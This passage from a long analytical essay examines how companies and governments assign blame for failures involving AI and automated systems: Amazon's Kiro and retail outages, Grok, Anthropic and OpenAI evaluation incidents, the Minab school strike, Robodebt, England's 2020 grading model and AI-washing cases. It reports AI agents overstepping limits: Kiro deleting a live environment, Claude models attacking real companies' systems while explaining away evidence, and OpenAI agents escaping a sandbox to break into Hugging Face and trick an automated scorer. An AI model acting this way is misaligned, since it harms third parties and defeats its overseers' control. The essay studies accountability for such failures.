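Rosner-Uddin also mentions an internal postmortem, in which engineers work out what went wrong. It would be better evidence than either the article or the reply. If the engineers blamed access controls in December, before reporters asked about the failure, Amazon did not invent that diagnosis for the press. If they blamed Kiro for deleting the environment, Amazon changed its description once the criticism began, as Hood's theory of blame avoidance would predict.

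### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon's case for "not AI" is that the same problem could occur with any developer tool, "AI powered or not", or with manual action. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Kiro was working under a role, a set of permissions, that allowed more than Amazon intended.
2. Under the intended permissions, the deletion could not have gone ahead.
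3. Any other tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage under that role.
4. Therefore the cause was the error in setting up the role, and not AI.

The first premise has some independent support. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but this time it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. Kiro's use of those permissions also supports the third premise, since the operator could presumably have typed the same commands. Amazon doesn't state the second premise, but it is plausible and the argument depends on it.

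The conclusion still doesn't follow. The premises explain how the deletion was possible, but not why it happened rather than something else the role allowed. Suppose the benefits office gives its caseworkers a login that mistakenly lets them erase claims, and a new program uses that login to clear a backlog by erasing 4,000 claims. Any caseworker could have done the same with that login. The office should fix the login, but it would also want to know why the program treated erasing claims as a way to clear the backlog.

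An argument of the same form would also imply that the permissions weren't the cause, because a tool that required confirmation before deleting a live environment would have done no damage under the same broad role. The outage required both the broad role and a tool that could delete the environment without confirmation, so "misconfigured access" and "the agent deleted it" are both true, just as the five descriptions of the cleaner's suspended payments are all true.

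"Coincidence" is a stronger claim than "could", and evidence could settle it. If engineers did 1,000 repairs by hand and Kiro did another 1,000, all under the same faulty role, and each deleted a live environment twice, Amazon would be right that the presence of AI was incidental. If Kiro did so 20 times and the engineers twice, the role would have made all 22 deletions possible, but using the agent would have added 18 that probably would not have happened otherwise. Only Amazon could have such figures. A tired engineer might well have made the same choice as Kiro, since deleting and rebuilding an environment is normal on a test system, but that possibility doesn't show how often engineers would do it.

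The remedy Amazon names fits both descriptions of the failure. Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards" and specifies one, mandatory peer review by a second person before anyone gets access to a production system. This would catch a bad decision by a human or an agent, which is consistent with Amazon's view that the type of tool doesn't matter. But if excessive permission had been the whole problem, correcting the role would have been enough, without adding a check on the decision itself.

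"User error" also leaves unclear who the user was. The person who set up the role may not have been the person who let Kiro work unwatched, and neither necessarily decided that an agent should inherit its operator's permissions. Because Amazon developed Kiro, deployed it and employed the people using it, its choice of words moved no legal responsibility to another company. But it could move blame from a product to an unnamed employee, a pattern Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

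A user can describe a very similar accident without choosing between the two causes. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a website and years of course data while using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were real and which were safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both plan and carry out the changes. Grigorev, who had no coding agent to sell, blamed himself but also described the agent's role, which warns other people who use one.

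### The March outages

Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the worst lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. This time Amazon agreed that an AI tool had played a part in one incident, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". But it maintained that the cause was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

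The argument about permissions doesn't apply here, because the tool gave advice and a person acted on it. By Amazon's own account, the tool drew on an old wiki page, an engineer followed its advice, and the system let the engineer's mistake spread. The engineer would presumably not have made that mistake if the advice had been right, so it is hard to see how the tool could be unrelated to the failure.

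The most charitable reading is that by "cause" Amazon meant the reason the outage was so large. Engineers often investigate failures this way, because they expect people to make mistakes and want to know why one mistake could do so much harm. Here, the reason was that the retail systems lacked limits. The convention is sensible and kinder to the engineer, but it treats the engineer's error and the tool's mistaken advice as equally incidental, and Amazon's explanation of the cause included only the engineer's error.

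Amazon could also reply that the engineer might have made the same mistake by reading the old wiki page directly. That may be true, since people do follow outdated instructions, and the right comparison, as with the Uber test car, is with what the engineer would have done without the tool. But the word "inferred" suggests that the tool drew a conclusion the page didn't state, and a person reading the page might also have noticed its date or asked a colleague. Someone would need to compare the page with the tool's answer to know.

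Roytburg, writing that week, quotes Amazon's blog post as blaming advice that "an agent" inferred, but the statement on Amazon's website uses "an AI tool". Amazon may have edited the post or given Fortune a slightly different text. The difference is small, but "tool", unlike "agent", implies a user.

An internal Amazon briefing note, drafted before a meeting about the outages, gave a different account of them. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the Financial Times report, the note described a "trend of incidents" whose characteristics included "Gen-AI assisted changes". It also listed as a contributing factor new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting. Roytburg says the Financial Times saw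 both versions.

Every sentence in Amazon's public denial could be true without contradicting the note. Amazon denied that any of the incidents involved "AI-written code", but an "AI-assisted change" is a wider category that includes code an engineer writes by hand on the advice of an AI tool. Amazon's "only one" also refers to a few outages over a week, while the trend in the note went back to the third quarter of the previous year.

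The deletion has at least two plausible explanations. Whoever wrote the first draft may have generalised from a single incident, and a colleague who checked the facts may have removed the phrase because it was wrong. Or someone may have removed it because it would embarrass a company that was urging its engineers to use AI. The two drafts show only that the description changed, and roughly when. The document's editing history might show who removed the phrase, whether they had new evidence, and whether reporters had already been in touch.

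A company's remedies can sometimes help to show what it believes caused a failure, but here the remedies are disputed too. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site, according to CNBC documents that Roytburg cites. She took this to mean closer scrutiny of AI-assisted work. The Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false, and said only that it had updated its internal guidance. A rule only for AI-assisted changes would be hard to reconcile with a cause "unrelated to AI", while a rule for every change to the checkout page would be consistent with either explanation.

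### Grok and the "code" in English

While Amazon distinguished its tool from the person using it, Elon Musk's company xAI distinguished a language model from the software around it in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first explained on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which placed part of the blame on people who had manipulated it. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that in some cases Grok had produced Nazi references without prompting.

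The Grok team then apologised and gave another cause, a 7 July update to "an upstream code path". It said it had removed the "deprecated code" and rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes the team as blaming a faulty system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot) rather than the underlying language model.

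Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists the instructions at issue, which are in ordinary English, although most readers would probably take "code" to mean something technical that a programmer got wrong. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply. xAI said these instructions had led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" to give an engaging answer.

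This explanation has merit because it gives a date and identifies instructions that people at xAI wrote and could remove. If the extremist posts began with the update and stopped when xAI removed the instructions, that is good evidence that the instructions were necessary to cause them. But the instructions don't fully explain the posts, because they mention neither Hitler nor Jews. Something in the model turned "reflect the tone" into praise for extremism, and a different model might have responded to an ugly post with a rude joke, or refused. In its phrase about "core values", xAI concedes that the model was supposed to have such values and that a few sentences were enough to override them.

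Anyone with access to several models could test this by giving each the same instructions and posts. If all of them produced extremist output, the instructions would deserve most of the blame, but if only Grok did, "code" would be a poor description of what went wrong. xAI made this test easier by publishing the revised system prompt, although an outsider would also need the full old prompt and the version of the model that was running that week.

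In the AlienChat case, the same distinction between a model and the system around it led the court to hold the developer responsible. Here, xAI had made both parts, so placing the fault in one of them did not change who was responsible, but it protected the reputation of the part the company would keep using.

xAI did not always describe its failures this way. On 15 July it explained two problems with its newer model, Grok 4, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Asked what it thought about a topic, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with them. In this account the model's own reasoning is part of the cause, even though the remedy was again to change the prompts. A company that always shielded its model from blame would not have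 published it.

### Anthropic's two diagnoses

Like Amazon's failure, one at Anthropic combined a configuration mistake with a harmful action by the program. Anthropic later changed how it described them. During cybersecurity tests, several of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

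Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment is how far a model behaves as its developers intend.) Anthropic said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

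Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew much of this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic now found two kinds of misaligned behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements.

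Researchers got much of the new evidence by returning a model to a point partway through an incident, changing what it could see, and observing what it did next. Clearer signs that the target was real made Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that it had not attacked only because it took the target for a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

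The re-runs also undermined the reassuring result from July. The newest model had stopped during the original incident, but it continued the attack in most re-runs from the same starting points. So even a complete incident log can mislead, because it records only one of the many outcomes the program might have produced. An investigator who asks whether Kiro "would" delete an environment has the same difficulty, since a single log can show only that it did so once.

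Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Amazon's second premise is the same kind of claim, but Anthropic didn't conclude that AI was not the cause. It wrote that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". Amazon could apply this standard by asking whether its agent Kiro, which had mistakenly been given too much access, should have deleted a live environment without checking with anyone.

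Anthropic is not a neutral source, even though it accepts both causes. It argues for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development, and evidence that models misbehave supports that argument. A finding of "misalignment" can also shift attention from the people who left the connection open to the model. Anthropic's July report did list checks that it and its testing partner could have made, including validating internet access paths before the tests and monitoring the tests as they ran. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has since agreed to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff. Its findings would be better evidence than Anthropic's reassessment of itself.

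### OpenAI, California and the word "rogue"

Anthropic began looking for such incidents because of a more serious one at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) first announced this as a "security incident during model evaluation". By late August, OpenAI was calling the models' actions "misaligned" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also faulted itself for not applying the safeguards it uses for public products to these tests, and for being slow to act on warning signs that one of its teams noticed in late May.

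In its first announcement, OpenAI said that the models had broken in to get the solutions to their test. Outside investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that the agents could already produce the answers. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. This failure calls for different precautions, because keeping the solutions somewhere safer would not have removed the agents' reason to attack. The investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and concentrated on one week in July, the period OpenAI had asked them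 to examine.

In November, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A senior AWS employee had also called the outages at Amazon "entirely foreseeable". *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

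The state's lawyers also relabelled the technology, defining AI models as "complex software", which makes the case sound like one about any other dangerous product. But their complaint still depends on the agents having acted on their own, because it alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively. The more predictable the misbehaviour was, the stronger the case against the people who ran the test. Calling a failure an AI failure therefore helps the developer if nobody could have expected the behaviour, but hurts if the developer had been warning about it for years, as the complaint says OpenAI had.

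The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with "misaligned model activity". He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic's incidents lend this some support. But Pusateri's response also resembles the barrier to accountability that Nissenbaum called "bugs", because he presented a failure as a hazard of the whole technology and said little about OpenAI's own decisions. OpenAI had disclosed more about those decisions in its August account than Pusateri did in November, when the company faced a lawsuit.

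Both sides agree that the models acted outside their task and that the safeguards were inadequate. They disagree about whether OpenAI should have expected the attack and whether it misled the public about its precautions. The answers depend largely on what its staff knew and when, which will be in internal messages and monitoring records. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

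## Government accounts of failed automated decisions

A government has more control than a company over the account of its failure, because it may investigate itself and can classify what it finds. But courts and later governments can force officials to explain themselves, so the record of a failed public programme is sometimes much fuller than the record of a company outage.

### The Minab school strike

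On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A week later President Trump blamed Iran, not a machine. But video showed a Tomahawk missile hitting the neighbouring naval base, and the US is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

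On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the US responsible. Airwars recounts that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to the naval base, but satellite images show that a wall had separated the two since at least 2016.

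Meanwhile, critics also suspected Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Pentagon and Anthropic had just quarrelled in public over military uses of AI, and reporters had linked Claude to the American capture of Venezuela's president. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* accused the military of using it to "identify targets for airstrikes on Iran". The Decoder repeated a report that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The OECD incident database entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), names the model in its headline but says its exact use is uncertain.

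None of this shows that Claude chose the school. Even if it did suggest 1,000 targets, the school may not have been among them. There is much better evidence that the military used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers plan strikes. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Claude worked inside Maven, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes its role as scanning and summarising documents.

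Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the people who compile target lists. The naval base was a fixed site, so it had probably been on a list that Central Command had maintained for decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. This account is plausible, but much of it describes how the US normally selects targets rather than what anyone did with this one.

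Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school. That may be true of a system instructed to search for schools, but it doesn't excuse the software the military actually had, which apparently gave no warning that stopped the strike.

### Baker's argument and its critics

Kevin Baker (2026), in the Guardian article *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, argues that the dispute over Claude distracted people from the real causes. He says that language models had nothing to do with the targeting and attributes the deaths to choices people had made over many years. Part of his case is that an intelligence database still listed the school as a military building. But his central argument, as the blogger Tom (2026) summarises it, is that targeting systems such as Maven put people's decisions to kill beyond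 accountability, whether or not anyone intended that.

Later reporting supports Baker's account of the database. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the people planning strikes. Schwartz, in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, cites a report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sharply downgraded an office Congress set up in 2022 to prevent accidental strikes on civilians, and that Central Command had one person working on the problem when the war began. A stronger office might have caught the error. Asking only whether Claude picked the target leaves out both the unshared note and the weakened office.

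Baker's and Albergotti's headlines separate human error from AI, which works only if "AI" means a chatbot or a machine that makes the choice itself. According to Tom's summary, Baker held that Maven had carried the school through to a strike order. Klare describes Maven as AI-powered, so "AI was not to blame" may be right about Claude but still too broad.

Calling a failure "human error" can also leave people unaccountable. The legal scholar Crootof (2026) notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the US called its 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, a "tragic incident". It called a 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians a "tragic mistake". Neither phrase mentions a machine, or anyone who could have acted differently. Human Rights Watch objects to the same tendency in the Minab case, saying in *Iran* (2026)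 that the use of outdated intelligence "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, gives the main argument for keeping AI in the explanation. It accepts that AI may not have produced the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI turned it into operational decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to check it. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If each of 1,000 targets needed half an hour of checking in the 48 hours before a war, the checks would take 500 hours of work. Twenty reviewers could finish in 25 hours each, but four would need 125 hours each. Those four would have to skip most of the checks or do them badly, even if the software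 made no mistakes.

This argument also has a gap, because a slower campaign with the same database might still have destroyed the school. The base had been a known site for years, so analysts could have checked it long before anyone was in a hurry. In July CNN reported that the military's intelligence software had flagged its data on the site as old, and that users had ignored the warning. If so, the software was right on this point. But people who have to approve targets quickly are also more likely to ignore a warning. Records of who opened the file, and for how long, would help to show whether speed made a difference.

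### The unpublished findings

Investigators probably have those records, but the Pentagon has not published their report. KEYT reported in July that the investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official said the report was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted the head of Central Command as saying in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". More than 120 days after the strike, the government had still not directly accepted blame, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck.

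In July, members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, said that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A week after the elections, the Pentagon still said the investigation was ongoing.

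The closest thing to an official finding on AI is therefore a leak. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the review who described a "cascade of preventable failures", including gaps in the information about the site, cuts in civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI. If their account is accurate, Baker was right about the database and there was reason for the concern about automation in Opinio Juris. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, names only AI in its headline, although its text gives several causes.

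"Overreliance on AI" is a more useful phrase than "AI error" because it implies that someone relied on the system. An investigator can then ask who decided how far to trust Maven, who cut the time for checks, and who knew about both. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime, because American forces had aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The mission reached this conclusion about people's conduct without settling what the software did. Brest (2026) reports in *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* that three inspectors general are also reviewing the war as a whole.

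### Robodebt

The central calculation in Australia's Robodebt scheme was a division, which required no language model or machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that welfare recipients had reported with income figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, while the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. If the reported earnings did not match the tax office's figures, the department asked the recipient to explain. When someone did not reply, or could not produce payslips that might be several years old, the system used income averaging, which spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, and calculated a debt.

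To see what goes wrong, suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight to someone with no work, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A casual fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. The work then stops, and the picker correctly receives $500 a fortnight for the next 13 fortnights.

The tax office recorded $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats the picker as earning $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. That is $900 over the limit, so the system calculates that the benefit should have fallen by $450, to $50. At $450 for each of 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850, although the picker owes nothing and the system started from correct figures.

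Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Staff had used averaging before, though they had often got pay records from employers first. The new scheme made recipients responsible for getting these records and increased the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at its height. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

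The department never called the scheme AI. It launched it as the "Online Compliance Intervention", then renamed it "Employment Income Confirmation" and later "Check and Update Past Income", and averaging continued under all three names. The name that lasted, "Robodebt", came from critics. It suggests a machine acting alone, and a minister might have used it as an excuse, but the people who popularised it were mostly trying to hold the government accountable for the debts.

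A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It used its powers to compel testimony and departmental documents to trace the proposal through government. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging in this way would be inconsistent with the law. In early 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, was briefed that the law would need to change. Cabinet later received a version of the proposal stating that no change was needed. The Commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why the advice had changed. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the findings against him.

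The program's code would not have shown how officials and ministers acted. The Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the senior official at Human Services, had known that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It criticised Alan Tudge, a later minister, for abusing his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and the Department of Social Services left it as a draft.

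In her report, however, Holmes called removing people from the process a key factor in the harm. An employee who had to phone the fruit picker's employer would have learned within minutes that the work had stopped. Automation made it easy to send a demand without that call, and officials chose to do so. The Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them, and neither depends on whether a program counts as AI.

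The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients, but did not establish that averaging was unlawful. The Commission later found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman.

### England's "mutant algorithm"

In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the British education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's school exams in England. He instructed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to ensure as far as possible that grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years". Teachers had to submit a grade for each pupil and rank their pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest.

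For larger classes, Ofqual's standardisation model set aside the teachers' grades and kept the ranking. It began with the school's own results in the subject over recent years, then adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. For each grade, the predicted share of pupils was

*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of past pupils who got the grade, *q* is the share expected of this year's pupils given their earlier results, *p* is the share expected of the past pupils given theirs, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils with earlier results on file. If 5 per cent of past pupils got the top grade, *q* is 12 per cent, *p* is 7 per cent and *r* is 0.8, the prediction is 5 + 0.8 × (12 − 7), or 9 per cent. The model then assigned the predicted grades in order of rank, with a further adjustment to keep the national results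 consistent.

Suppose 20 pupils take physics at a school where *q* and *p* are equal, so that its history decides. Ignoring the national adjustment, the results might look like this:

| Grade | Teachers' grades | School's past share | Grades awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 3 | 5% | 1 |
| A | 6 | 20% | 4 |
| B | 7 | 35% | 7 |
| C | 4 | 25% | 5 |
| D | 0 | 15% | 3 |

The pupil ranked second drops from A* to A because only one pupil in 20 used to get an A*. The bottom three get Ds, although their teachers thought none of them deserved a D. In all, 13 of the 20 get a lower grade than their teachers proposed, and no pupil could have prevented this by working harder than last year's class.

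The model lowered about 39 per cent of the grades teachers across England had given for A-levels, which decide most university places. Teachers' grades counted in full for classes of five or fewer and in part for slightly larger ones, because past results are a poor guide to such small groups. Private schools had more small classes, so they benefited. After four days of protests, Williamson abandoned the model and let pupils have their teachers' grades if these were higher.

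On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The algorithm had done what the government asked, although "mutant" implies that it had changed from what it was supposed to be. Teachers had proposed an A or A* for about 38 per cent of A-level entries, compared with about 25 per cent awarded the year before. Any method that kept to the earlier distribution of grades would have had to lower a great many of them, whether a formula or a committee applied it.

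Johnson's description was fairer about Ofqual's own choices. The instruction required Ofqual to limit grades nationally, but Ofqual chose to rely heavily on each school's past results and to protect small classes. Those choices determined which pupils lost out. A different model could have spread the losses differently, though it could not have avoided them.

Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned the day before Johnson's speech. On the day of the speech, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior official at the Department for Education, would leave early. Williamson stayed in his post for another year. The IEEE editorial's complaint that responsible people kept their positions was therefore true of Williamson but not of Collier or Slater. The timing doesn't prove that Johnson's phrase kept Williamson in his post, since prime ministers have many reasons to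 keep or dismiss a colleague.

The phrase didn't stop people from connecting the downgraded grades to the policy behind the model. They could do so without a Royal Commission because Williamson's instruction was already public and Ofqual had published a long technical account of the model on results day. In September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told a parliamentary committee that the regulator had first advised holding exams with social distancing, and that the minister had decided otherwise. He also acknowledged that Ofqual had been wrong to think the public would ever accept the results.

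### What the label changed

Both officials and critics blamed the machine. Johnson did so as an official, but in the Minab case critics of the war and of AI companies raised the alarm about Claude, while the president blamed Iran and others blamed old data. Calling it an AI failure could still have helped officials. If everyone expects an investigation to settle whether a chatbot chose the target, a truthful "no" may seem to clear the people who kept the old record and reduced the checks. The people who coined "Robodebt" ran a similar risk, although the Commission's findings went well beyond the software.

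Denying that a system is AI can also protect officials. A minister could have correctly said that income averaging was not AI, and a law that covered only machine learning would have missed a scheme that wronged hundreds of thousands of people. Canada's immigration department uses a processing tool called Chinook that does not appear in the federal register of AI systems. In the Minab case, a finding that blamed only "outdated intelligence" would exclude Maven from any review limited to AI failures, even if the pace Maven allowed had made the old data more dangerous.

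Without deciding whether averaging was AI, Holmes could ask who had received the legal advice, what they had done with it and who had changed the Cabinet paper. Those questions also counter agency laundering, because an official who must hand over emails cannot cite the program's output instead of giving a reason. But the power to compel documents helps only when someone decides to use it. Robodebt ended in 2019, and the Commission began only in 2022, after a change of government, when the ministers it would question were in opposition. The new government's political interest in the inquiry is a reason to read its terms of reference with care, but the documents dated from years earlier.

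These cases are a poor guide to how often a label shields anyone from blame. They involved dead children, hundreds of thousands of false debts and a whole year group's exam results, so reporters and politicians kept asking questions long after the first explanation. Inquiries also tend to find human decisions because they look for them. A benefits office that stops one person's payments for several weeks will probably face a complaint and perhaps an appeal. If the office blames "a system error", nobody may have the time or the legal power to find out who set the threshold that stopped the payments.

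## Court cases and enforcement over AI claims and denials

Courts and some regulators can demand records that a company would rather keep private, such as contracts, internal messages and data from the day of a failure. Their files often contain both what a company claimed when it sold a system and what it argued once somebody sued. But these cases are not typical, because most people who lose a little money to faulty software never sue, and most civil lawsuits in the United States end in a settlement, often a confidential one.

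### AI washing

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settled charges against two investment advisers over their claims about AI. From 2019 to 2023 Delphia, a Toronto firm, had said that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the AI capabilities it claimed. It also found that Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings, and no court tested them.

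The SEC also objected to a "liability hedge clause" in Global Predictions' client contract, a term that tries to limit an adviser's liability. A client would have paid for an AI expert and accepted, at least on paper, that the firm owed less if the advice was bad. This is close to the barrier Nissenbaum called ownership without liability.

In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he raised over $42 million by fraud. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, a notice of the lawsuit, alleges that he told investors the app used AI to complete purchases without human involvement, when contract workers were typing in many of the orders. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's (2025) summary of the allegations, he claimed automation rates above 90 per cent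 when the true rate was "essentially zero". Nate dissolved in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars. The D&O Diary's *Tech Exec Charged with AI Washing Related Securities Fraud* (2025) lists one criminal count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. These are all accusations that the government has to prove.

If the allegations are true, the label "AI" hid human workers. A customer whose parcel went to the wrong address would have blamed a machine for a worker's typing error, and nobody would have asked how many orders the worker had to type an hour.

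The SEC alleges that the automated "bots" Nate later added were far less advanced than Saniger had promised and crashed when a website changed slightly. A defendant could argue that a bot is AI under some definition, just as an official can argue about the benefits office's calculator. The defendant would find it much harder to argue that an app works "without human involvement" while people are typing in the orders. When a company makes a specific claim like this, a regulator can prove AI washing without first deciding what AI is.

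Sometimes the AI label hardly matters to the alleged offence. In May 2026 the SEC accused a Texas man, Nathan Fuller, of raising about $12.3 million from roughly 150 investors for an "AI-powered" trading robot. Particle.news' *SEC Charges Texas Man Over $12.3 Million AI-Branded Crypto Fraud* (2026) reports the allegation that he took at least $6.2 million for himself and used about $5.5 million to pay earlier investors. Those sums make up about 95 per cent of the money, so if the SEC is right, this would have been fraud whatever he had called the robot.

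### Tesla's Autopilot and its drivers

Unlike Nate's AI, Tesla's Autopilot existed and worked, and the dispute is about how much its name implied it could do. Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. It is a "Level 2" system on the scale engineers use, so the driver must watch the road the whole time. But a partly staged 2016 Tesla commercial told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

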